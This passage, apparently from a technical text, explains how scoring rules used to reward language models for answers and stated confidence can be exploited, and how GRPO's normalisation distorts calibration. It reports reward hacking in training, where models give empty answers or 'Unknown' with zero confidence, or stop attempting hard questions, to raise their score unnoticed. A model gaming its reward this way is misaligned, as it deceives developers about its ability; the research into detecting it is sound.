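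Hudson tested the method by training small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training deliberately rewarded influence over the decision. Models trained with an ordinary log score became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results soon stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy over all actions and the decision maker's results both kept rising. In one version, the competing forecasts came from the same model with different parts of its network randomly switched off, so they disagreed somewhat, and the method still worked. This version also removed steering that a model had already learned, and did so faster than training that only stopped rewarding it. However, the forecasts differed at random, and neither predictor reliably knew more than the other, unlike in the solar example,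 where one predictor is better informed.

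## Rewarding a language model for its answer and its stated confidence

A language model that answers a question and states its confidence is in much the same position as an adviser who recommends a project and forecasts its success. The developer can score the stated confidence only for the answer the model gave. The most common reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, does not depend on the stated confidence, so it is only weakly proper as a score for that confidence.

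Tan and colleagues used this reward to train a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on BigMath, a large set of mathematics problems. Before this training, the model solved 25 per cent of the test problems and stated an average confidence of 95 per cent. Afterwards, it solved 67 per cent and stated an average confidence of 99 per cent. Its stated confidence was also nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 53 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50 per cent by chance.

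### The price of a wrong answer

The same reward encourages guessing. "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0, so a model with even a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected reward if it guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess at hard exam questions. The resulting *hallucinations* are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence.

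Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade answers as either right or wrong. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so this grading favours guessing even when nobody trains on it directly. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. It is still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

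Many human exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t. Kalai and colleagues give the penalty that achieves this, t/(1 − t), in a scheme that pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. A model with a 60 per cent chance expects 0.6 − 0.4 · 3 = −0.6 and does better to abstain, but with an 80 per cent chance it expects 0.8 − 0.2 · 3 = 0.2 and should answer. Paying 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer has the same effect, because subtracting 0.75 from each of these scores and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

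The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 30 right, while another answers 30 of them and gets 25 right. The first ranks higher on accuracy, by 30 to 25. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, the first scores 30 − 210 = −180 and the second scores 25 − 15 = 10.

No single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They propose an *open rubric*, in which each question includes the rules for grading errors and abstentions, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so a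 developer who cared about accuracy had a reason to leave the safeguard out. Kalai and colleagues report that open rubrics gave developers a reason to adopt it.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that penalties based only on a model's answer ignore how the model spreads its uncertainty. Two models that give the same wrong answer get the same score, even if one assigned almost as much probability to "I don't know" and the other to a second wrong answer.

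Abstention also conveys little about confidence. In the version that gives a score of 0.75 for abstaining, the honest-score curve stays at 0.75 when the model's chance of being correct, p, is below 0.75, and equals p above that. A user who sees an abstention can't tell whether p was 0.7 or 0.1, and raising p from 0.1 to 0.7 doesn't improve the model's score.

Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters using a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, then told it to answer every question and state a confidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, its expected calibration error was 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.37 of a model trained on correctness alone. Damani and colleagues also suggest that a model that learns to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them and so never learn to answer them.

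### A confidence score on its own

Different users have different thresholds, so it's more useful to have the model state its confidence as a number and score that. The Brier score would be enough if somebody else had fixed the answer, but the model also writes the answer, which creates a worse version of the adviser's steering problem. The adviser could steer the company only towards projects that existed, while a language model can always produce an answer that is sure to be wrong, such as a blank, and give it a confidence of 0. That report is perfectly calibrated and earns a Brier score of 0, the highest possible, while an honest attempt at a question the model has a 90 per cent chance of getting right earns −0.09 on average.

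Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained to answer HotpotQA questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its Brier penalty and calibration error were both 0.00. On those two figures alone, it would have ranked as the best model in the study. Tan and colleagues got the same result on four data sets, with the Brier score and with the log score. Accuracy was below 0.1% in every case.

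One way to prevent this is to keep the reward for confidence from influencing the answer. In another version, Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the output after the answer, where the model analysed its uncertainty and stated a number. The model was then like the forecaster who cannot affect the weather. It kept an accuracy of 62.0 per cent, with a calibration error of 0.08. However, this training no longer teaches the model to answer better.

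### Applying the test

Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Rewarding both the answer and its stated confidence requires the honest-score curve T(p) to rise with p over the whole range, as with the adviser.

A model whose best answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct can lower that chance to anything between 0 and 0.6 by sometimes giving nonsense instead. If T falls anywhere as the chance of being correct rises, the model gains reward on some questions by making its answers worse.

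Tan and colleagues prove that this condition reduces to a single comparison. The slope of T at p is again f(p) − g(p). As the stated confidence increases, a proper rule never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one, so the gap between f and g is smallest at zero. An auditor who already knows the rule is proper only has to compare the rewards for a right answer and a wrong answer at a stated confidence of 0. If the right answer gets the smaller reward, there are questions on which a policy scores higher by failing on purpose. "On purpose" here means only that the policy produces an answer that is sure to fail, whether or not it plans to.

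| Chance of being right, p | Correctness only | Brier score only | Correctness plus one Brier term | Correctness plus double Brier term | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (failing on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
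| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damani and colleagues propose a reward of correctness plus one Brier term. At zero confidence, this reward is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so it passes. It is the Brier score with a bonus for success, which Othman and Sandholm constructed in 2010 as a payment rule for a company choosing between projects. Its curve is T(p) = p².

The rule fails if a developer doubles the weight of the Brier term, as one who wants better calibration might reasonably do. At zero confidence, a right answer then earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The curve becomes T(p) = 2p² − p, which is negative for every chance between 0 and one half. For a model with a 40 per cent chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.08 for trying and 0 for failing on purpose. The reward is still strictly proper for the confidence in whatever answer the model gives, so testing only the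 confidence part would not reveal the problem.

Only the ratio of the weights matters. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper score passes if the reward for correctness is at least as large as the biggest gap between the score's penalties for a right and a wrong answer at the same confidence. For the Brier score that gap is 1, so doubling the Brier term requires a correctness reward of at least 2. For the log score the gap is unlimited, because the penalty for a right answer grows without bound as the stated confidence approaches 0. With a correctness reward of 1 and a log score at full weight, failing on purpose has a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of being right is below about 0.65.

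The log score becomes usable if the model cannot state a confidence too close to 0. Tan and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and converted it to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. In one reward, they chose a weight of about 0.19 for the log term so that a right answer earned slightly more than a wrong one even at the lowest possible confidence. Models trained on this reward stayed about as accurate as those trained on correctness only. The reward's formula fails the test over the full range from 0 to 1, but the result does not contradict the test's prediction, because the available confidence values ruled out the exploit.

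Abstention penalties and confidence rewards are closely related. Suppose the model takes many versions of the same exam at once, one for each threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. It states its confidence c once, and the developer enters its answer in every version with a threshold below c and abstains in the rest. If the version with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 2c − c² in total and a wrong one earns −c². Since 2c − c² equals 1 − (1 − c)², this reward is correctness plus one Brier term. Tan and colleagues prove that any set of non-negative weights gives a reward that passes at least the weak form of the test, and that every passing reward has this form apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

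### What happened in training

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the reward with one Brier term worked as intended. Compared with training on correctness only, it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 63.0 to 62.1 per cent and calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On mathematics, it lowered accuracy from 72.9 to 72.7 per cent and calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The model's stated confidence was much less reliable on kinds of question it had not trained on. Across six other data sets, the HotpotQA model's average calibration error was 0.21, which was still lower than the 0.46 from training on correctness only.

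In July 2026, Tan and colleagues tested both the rewards that fail and those that pass. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on BigMath, the harder mathematics set DeepMath-103K, HotpotQA, and a modified version of HotpotQA. They also ran some of the experiments on Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, and the results largely agreed with the theory. They switched off the step in the training algorithm that divides rewards by their spread, because that step can itself cause overconfidence.

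HotpotQA-Modified is the most informative of the four, because it varies how much of the needed information the model gets. Each original question comes with ten source texts, two of which contain the needed facts. Tan and colleagues removed two irrelevant sources to make an easy question, one relevant and one irrelevant source to make a medium one, and both relevant sources to make a hard one. For the hard questions, the model could rely only on what it remembered. The table gives the share of correct answers after training.

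| Reward used in training | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 | 0.531 | 0.323 |
| Correctness plus one Brier term | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 | 0.511 | 0.312 |
| Correctness plus double Brier term | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.319 |
| Correctness plus log score | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.275 |
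| Brier score only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Log score only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, one Brier term caused almost no loss of accuracy. The double term removed 16 per cent of the correct answers on easy questions, 45 per cent on medium ones and 54 per cent on hard ones. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the model gives up on questions where its chance of being right is below one half, since more of the hard questions fall below that threshold. The log score, whose threshold is 0.65, removed more correct answers at every level of difficulty. Towards the end of training, models that had learned the exploit gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

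The instructions could complicate the interpretation, because they told the models to maximise their score and explained that higher confidence would raise the score for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. But the instructions for Qwen 2.5 3B were the same for every reward and did not include the formula, so the model could not have learned from them that failing on purpose increases the reward with a double Brier term but not with a single one. The differences between the rows must have come from training, which made higher-scoring outputs more common. Othman and Sandholm derived their condition for an adviser who knows her payment rule and picks the most profitable recommendation, but here it also predicted the behaviour of policies that were never shown their reward formula.

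The exploit could be hard to notice. Tan and colleagues point out that a model's overall accuracy may still rise during training if it gives up on hard questions while improving on easy ones. To detect this, a developer would have to compare the model's accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a model trained only on correctness. The stated confidence wouldn't reveal the exploit, because a confidence of 0 in the answer "Unknown" is accurate.

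### Where training and the theory parted

On BigMath, the double Brier term did almost no harm. The model solved 31.9 per cent of the hard problems, compared with 32.3 per cent when trained only on correctness. It can't have had better than an even chance on most of those problems, so it could have raised its reward by giving up on many of them, but it kept trying. Tan and colleagues leave open when the exploit appears.

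DeepMath shows the opposite discrepancy. With the double Brier term, the model stopped solving even the easy problems, although it could learn to solve 53 per cent of them when trained on correctness. It must have been able to learn to solve some of them more than half the time, so failing them all did not maximise even this flawed reward. The model's low starting accuracy may explain this. Before reinforcement learning, it solved only 16 per cent of the DeepMath problems, and at that level failing on purpose earns a higher reward on nearly all of them. Once it had stopped solving problems, training had no right answers left to reinforce. In contrast, accuracy on BigMath's easy problems started at 45 per cent. If this explanation is right, an auditor should apply the test to a model's accuracy at the start of training as well as to the accuracy it could reach.

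Damani and colleagues had looked for the exploit earlier and found it only in an artificial task. Their model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The instructions allowed it to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. When trained on correctness plus the log score, it answered −1 almost every time and its accuracy was zero. When a Brier term replaced the log score, it predicted 34.4 per cent of the draws correctly. On HotpotQA, training with the log score gave an accuracy of 59.5 per cent, which was slightly lower than with the Brier term, and the model showed no sign of failing deliberately.

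Part of that gap may come from how Damani and colleagues measured accuracy. They trained on questions with missing paragraphs but reported accuracy on questions with all the relevant paragraphs, where a model that gave up only on the hard cases would lose little accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Tan and colleagues' experiment the log reward lowered accuracy to 20 per cent even on complete questions. Damani and colleagues suspect that both the data and the size of the model matter, and their model had more than twice as many parameters as Tan and colleagues' model.

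A reward that passes the test can also produce a less accurate model. Tan and colleagues tried one called the *Brier-log hybrid*, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The many-exams construction produces this reward when every threshold has the same weight. The model trained with it solved 26 per cent of all DeepMath problems, compared with 42 per cent when the reward was for correctness only and 41 per cent when it included one Brier term. Nothing in the theory gives a model a reason to fail on purpose under this reward.

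The starting point may again be responsible. Before reinforcement learning, the model's average stated confidence on DeepMath was 93 per cent. Suppose it states 0.93 on every question and is right 16 per cent of the time. Its expected hybrid reward is then −1.30. If it gives up and states 0, it gets 0. If it keeps trying and honestly states 0.16, its expected reward is 0.01. Nearly all the improvement comes from lowering the confidence. The honest report is still best, as the theorem guarantees, but the margin over giving up is so small that noise in training could easily hide it.

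Correctness plus one Brier term has a milder form of the same weakness. Because its curve is p², a model that raises its chance of answering a question correctly from 0.05 to 0.10 gains only 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under correctness only. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 gains 0.0925. The reward therefore increases least when the model improves on the questions it finds hardest. A developer could train on correctness first and add the confidence term once the model answers reasonably well, though the experiments described here don't compare that order with the alternatives.

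### Choosing among the rewards that pass

Rewards that pass differ in how heavily they penalize overstated and understated confidence. Under one Brier term, a model with a 0.7 chance of being right loses 0.04 whether it states 0.9 or 0.5. Under the Brier-log hybrid, it loses 0.13 for stating 0.9 and 0.05 for stating 0.5, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better to err on the low side. Tan and colleagues ordered eight rewards by how heavily they penalize overconfidence, and found that models trained with heavier penalties tended to be less overconfident. On BigMath, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 percentage points when only correctness was rewarded, by 18 points under a reward with a light penalty, and by 2 points under one Brier term. Under one of the rewards with a heavier penalty, average confidence was 4 points below accuracy.

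A developer may also want the model to decline some questions. When both relevant sources are missing, "not enough information" is arguably a better answer than a guess that is right one time in five, though Tan and colleagues list this choice as unsettled. The double Brier term produces something like abstention when the chance of being correct is below one half, but as a side effect of a weight that someone may have picked for other reasons. Setting the threshold explicitly is safer. With correctness plus one Brier term, a reward of 0.25 for "I don't know" makes abstaining better whenever p² is below 0.25, which means a chance below one half. For a threshold of 0.75, the reward would need to be 0.5625. Above the threshold, stating its true confidence still earns the model the highest expected reward.

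All these experiments used models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. A larger model would start with higher accuracy, so fewer questions would fall below the threshold where failing earns more reward, but it might also find the exploit sooner. The theorem covers questions with a single answer that is entirely right or entirely wrong. Extending it to essays, partial credit and questions with several acceptable answers needs further work.

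The outcome in these rewards is also whatever the automatic check records. For HotpotQA, Tan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word-overlap score against the reference answer exceeded 0.7. The confidence that earns the most reward is then the probability that the answer passes this check. That probability is lower than the probability that the answer is true if the check often rejects correct answers in unusual wording, and higher if it often accepts wrong answers that share most of their words with the reference answer.

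## How the training algorithm can alter a proper score

A training algorithm first converts each reward into another number, and that number determines which outputs become more probable. If the conversion changes which report does best, a strictly proper reward can train a model to misreport, and auditing the reward formula alone won't reveal the fault. Tan and colleagues switched off one such conversion before testing their rewards for answers and stated confidence.

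That conversion is part of *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models to reason. For each question, the training program takes five steps.

1. Sample several outputs from the policy. The experiments described here used between 2 and 16.
2. Score each output with the reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
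5. Make outputs with a positive result more probable and outputs with a negative result less probable, in proportion to the size of the result.

The result of step 4 is the output's *advantage*. Step 3 compares each output with others on the same question, which makes training less noisy. Step 4 puts all questions on the same scale, so a question whose rewards barely differ has about as much influence as one whose rewards differ widely.

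### Why the mean is harmless and the division is not

Suppose a model forecasts an event that has a probability of 0.7 given the model's information. Half of the outputs in the group report 0.7 and half report 0.9, and all of them are scored against the same outcome. The table follows the Brier score through steps 3 and 4.

| Stage | Report | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average at a probability of 0.7 |
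|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| After subtracting the mean | 0.7 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| After subtracting the mean | 0.9 | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| After dividing | 0.7 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| After dividing | 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

Subtracting the mean lowers both reports' scores by the same amount under each outcome, so the honest report stays 0.04 ahead on average. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, prove that this holds for any reports. In a group of G outputs, subtracting the mean multiplies each output's true expected advantage by (G − 1)/G, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

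Dividing by the standard deviation reverses the order of the reports. The standard deviation is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, so the division enlarges the rewards four times as much when the event happens. Before the division, a report of 0.9 usually earns a small gain and occasionally a large loss. Afterward, the gain and the loss are the same size, and the gain is more frequent, so the report of 0.9 has the higher average reward.

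For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec give the expected advantage of a report r as approximately

p · (S(r, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (S(r, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀,

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if it doesn't. (In practice a tiny constant added to each σ prevents division by zero.) The score therefore has a weight of 1/σ₁ under one outcome and 1/σ₀ under the other. Good Judgment Open's rule had the same flaw, and the same formula gives the best report:

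(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

In the example this comes to 0.90. If the group has only two outputs and their scores differ, the division removes the size of the difference and preserves only which output scored higher. Training then becomes a winner-takes-all contest between the two, with the same incentive to exaggerate.

The best report also moves as the policy moves. If all the reports are close to some value m, the tangent formulas for proper scores show that a small change in the report changes the score in proportion to 1 − m if the event happens and to m if it doesn't. The ratio of σ₁ to σ₀ is therefore 1 − m to m. Substituting this into the formula gives a new best report whose odds are the odds of p multiplied by the odds of m. A policy that starts out honest at 0.7, with odds of 7 to 3, has a new target with odds of 49 to 9, or about 0.84. Once its reports reach 0.84, the target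 is about 0.93, and the reports stop rising only at 1. If the probability is below one half, they fall to 0 instead.

The shape of the honest-score curve cancels out of this calculation, so switching from the Brier score to the log score, or to any other smooth strictly proper rule, doesn't help. Bereket and Leskovec suspected this but did not prove the general case. This calculation covers only reports that are close together.

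### What happened with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect where they knew the true probabilities. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category a hidden rate of yes answers, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In place of a language model, they used the log score to train a table that produced one probability, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. With the division, the trained table reported 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, almost exactly what such extreme reports should produce. Without the division, the error was 0.002.

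They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on data from a gene-perturbation experiment. Each question named a gene and asked how likely suppressing it was to strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in the cell. The test questions covered genes whose suppression was not in the training data.

| | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
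|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without it | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |

Accuracy here depends only on whether the report fell on the correct side of one half, so a developer who tracked accuracy would have noticed nothing. Two algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation had calibration errors of 0.038 and 0.040 on the gene task.

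The gene result may overstate the harm in ordinary use. Bereket and Leskovec tested the models trained with and without the division at the same late stage, because they wanted to see where training with the division would end up. But that model's reward on validation questions had begun to fall early, and a developer who monitored it would probably have stopped sooner.

Many training programs also limit how far a single update can change the probability of an output. This *clipping*, another possible source of bias, did not visibly harm calibration. Without the division, the calibration error on the synthetic questions was 0.005 even with an extremely tight limit.

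Three months earlier, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same problem in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. With the division, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9 per cent fell in those ranges. However, some outputs then switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish, so removing the division may require other measures to keep training stable.

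### Why the division is common anyway

GRPO became popular for mathematics and coding, where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The division is much less of a problem there, because the same answers are right each time the group is sampled. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO then maximizes an increasing function of the probability of a right answer, roughly the arcsine of its square root. On any single question, the best policy is still to answer correctly every time. The division changes how much weight training gives each question, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this weighting to the one that comes from maximizing the probability itself.

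When rewards are noisy and close together, as scores from a reward model often are, dividing by their small spread magnifies the noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division in that setting improved both the quality and the variety of a model's outputs. By October 2026, researchers working on calibration were explicitly choosing to omit the division. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does so for its Brier reward and cites Bereket and Leskovec as the reason.

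An auditor can apply the earlier five-step test to the advantage instead of the score. The auditor chooses a realistic spread of reports, computes each report's advantage under each outcome, and averages these advantages using the belief as the weight. The result depends on the spread, so the auditor should try groups like those the model produces both at the start of training and later.

### More than two outcomes

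Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the formula to events with any number of outcomes. If the available information gives outcome k a probability q(k), and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the scores when k occurs, then the division moves the best report for k to

q(k)/σ(k), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Honesty remains best only if σ(k) is the same for every outcome.

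The distortion can change which outcome a forecast favours instead of making the forecast overconfident. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Half of the reports in the group state these chances, and the other half state 40, 30 and 30 per cent. Since all the reports give the second candidate the same chance, their Brier scores barely differ if that candidate wins, and dividing by this small spread gives the outcome a large weight. The best report becomes about 27, 65 and 7 per cent, which makes the second candidate the favourite. Ye and colleagues prove that the division does sharpen forecasts whenever more likely outcomes have smaller spreads.

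They tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched a news archive and then forecast the outcomes of Polymarket events. Before training, its average Brier penalty (on a scale from 0 to 2) was 0.731. Training with the log score lowered this to 0.687 without the division and raised it to 0.779 with it. With a Brier reward, the figures were 0.673 without the division and 0.763 with it. About half of the gap between the Brier runs came from unusable outputs, which were scored as the worst possible forecast. Of 3,188 outputs, 121 were unusable with the division and 3 without. The log-score runs had 10 unusable outputs with the division and 13 without, so nearly all of the gap between them came from worse probabilities. The share of events in which the model's favourite won did not differ significantly in either comparison.

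The proof assumes that all outputs in a group rely on the same evidence. In the experiment, outputs for the same question could rely on different retrieved articles, so the theory describes only part of what the training program did.

### When one output affects another's reward

Subtracting the mean is safe because an ordinary score depends only on the output's own report and on the outcome. Some newer rewards also depend on the other outputs in the group, for example by adding a bonus for an answer that differs from the rest. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for such rewards, subtracting the mean changes what the policy learns. If an output raises the rewards of the others, it also raises the mean that the program subtracts from its own reward. In a group of K outputs, the update gives an output's effect on the others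 a weight of −1/(K − 1), whereas maximizing the group's total reward requires a weight of +1. Training therefore favours outputs that score higher than the rest of the group.

In one of their examples, a developer wants a model's answers to a survey question to match a population in which 60 per cent say yes and 40 per cent say no. The reward for an answer is twice its share in the population, minus the fraction of the model's other outputs that give the same answer. On average, this equals a quadratic score, which is proper, with the model's answer frequencies as the report and the population's shares as the belief. The best policy therefore says yes 60 per cent of the time.

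In a group of two, however, both outputs lose the same amount when they agree, and subtracting the mean cancels that loss. That leaves only twice the population share, which is a form of the linear score, so the policy learns to say yes every time. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, it says yes 80 per cent of the time with groups of four, 73 per cent with groups of eight, and no lower than 70 per cent even with very large groups.

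Gao and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen3.5-9B on survey questions put to people in many countries. They measured the squared distance between the model's answer frequencies and each country's, on questions it had not trained on. Training raised the error from 0.197 to 0.491 with groups of two, and lowered it only slightly, to 0.179, with groups of eight. These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so subtracting the group's mean reward was enough to cause the failure. Their correction, *Team-GRPO*, gives each output credit for the change it makes to the group's mean reward. It reduced the error to 0.081 with groups of two and 0.077 with groups of eight.

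### Five proper scores used to train one model

Two strictly proper scores may produce different models even when nothing distorts the incentive, because they penalize misreports differently and training stops long before the model is perfect. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. They subtracted the group's mean but did not divide by its standard deviation, and they varied only the score between runs.

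Besides the log and Brier scores, they used three others. The *spherical score* divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²). The two *beta scores* let the developer choose where the honest-score curve bends most. For Beta(2,8) this is at low probabilities, and for Beta(8,8) it is around one half. The last column of the table counts tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes.

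| Score used in training | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts. The differences between the first four are too small to rank them, because the main comparison trained each model only once. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the Brier penalty varied by up to 0.005 between runs with the same reward, and averaged 0.165 for models trained on the log score and 0.166 for those trained on the Brier score. The log score kept more of its advantage in calibration, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066 for the Brier score, though the worst log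 run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

Beta(8,8) did worst on both measures, perhaps because of its curvature. Its curve bends about 1,300 times less near a probability of 0.1 than near one half, so a small misreport there barely changes the expected score. Only 28.5 per cent of the test events happened, so many honest forecasts would have been low. However, this was a single run, and the models used very different amounts of computation. Every model trained for the same number of steps, but the longest outputs were about seven times the length of the shortest.

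### Caps, format penalties and ties to the starting model

Programmers usually limit extreme probabilities so that the log score can't reach minus infinity, but some ways of doing this let a model gain by misreporting. Turtel and colleagues raise any report below 0.001 to 0.001, and lower any report above 0.999 to 0.999, before scoring it. Reports beyond the same limit then get the same score, but no false report has a higher expected score than the true one. Ye and colleagues instead treat the probability of the actual outcome as at least 0.001, which puts a floor under the log score. Like the floor in FluSight's later rules, this makes the score slightly improper, because a model gains by reporting 0 for an event whenever the event's probability is below about 0.0027, though the expected gain is never more than 0.001.

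A model may also fail to state a usable probability, and the reward for such an output has to be low. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of −0.25. If a malformed output scored −0.1, the model would score better by producing one whenever its honest forecast lay between about 0.11 and 0.89. If a malformed output scored 0, a valid forecast could at best tie with it in expected score, and only when the model was completely certain. Bereket and Leskovec avoid this by giving malformed outputs the lowest score that a valid forecast can receive. Ye and colleagues prove that deducting points for bad formatting leaves the best forecasts unchanged, provided some policy can both forecast optimally and pass every format check.

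The last common addition is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the training program maximizes the reward minus β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the policy's distribution over outputs differs from the starting model's. Developers mostly use this penalty to keep a policy from exploiting errors in a reward model. With a proper score, the penalty pulls the report back towards the one the model gave before training.

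The size of the pull follows from a known result. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(expected reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a version of this result for GRPO. For the Brier score, the multiplying factor is a bell curve centred on the honest report, with a standard deviation of √(β/2). If the honest report is 0.7 and the starting model's reports form a bell curve around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best policy's reports centre on 0.80 when β = 0.005 and on about 0.73 when β = 0.001.

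Turtel and colleagues left the penalty out of their 2026 comparison because it trades forecast quality against closeness to the old model. A small penalty may do little harm. Bereket and Leskovec used a coefficient of 0.001 on the gene task, and their model was still well calibrated when they removed the division. The penalty's effect also depends on which model it refers to. In the 2025 Polymarket experiments, Turtel and colleagues repeatedly reset the reference to the current policy. This slows each round of training but doesn't keep the reports near the original model's.

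## Learned reward models as scores without an outcome

The rewards for stated confidence in the last two sections each depended on a fact that the policy didn't control, such as whether an event happened. A reward model's score, R(x, y), depends only on the prompt x and the output y, so nothing that anyone finds out later changes it.

Suppose the output makes a claim about an event, and the policy's information gives the event a probability p. The reward is the same whether or not the event happens, so the expected reward is

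p · R(x, y) + (1 − p) · R(x, y) = R(x, y).

The expected reward for an output does not depend on the policy's belief p, so the same output is best whether the policy is well informed or guessing. Under a strictly proper rule, a report of 0.55 would need a higher expected score than a report of 0.95 when the belief is 0.55, and a lower one when the belief is 0.95. That is impossible when each report has a fixed reward. The proof about a company with a deterministic decision rule worked the same way, except that the score there did not depend on beliefs about the project the company passed over, but did depend on other beliefs.

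A score that doesn't depend on the outcome can be weakly proper only if it gives every honest report the same reward. A reward model that scores "certainly" and "probably" differently after some prompt is therefore improper for that prompt.

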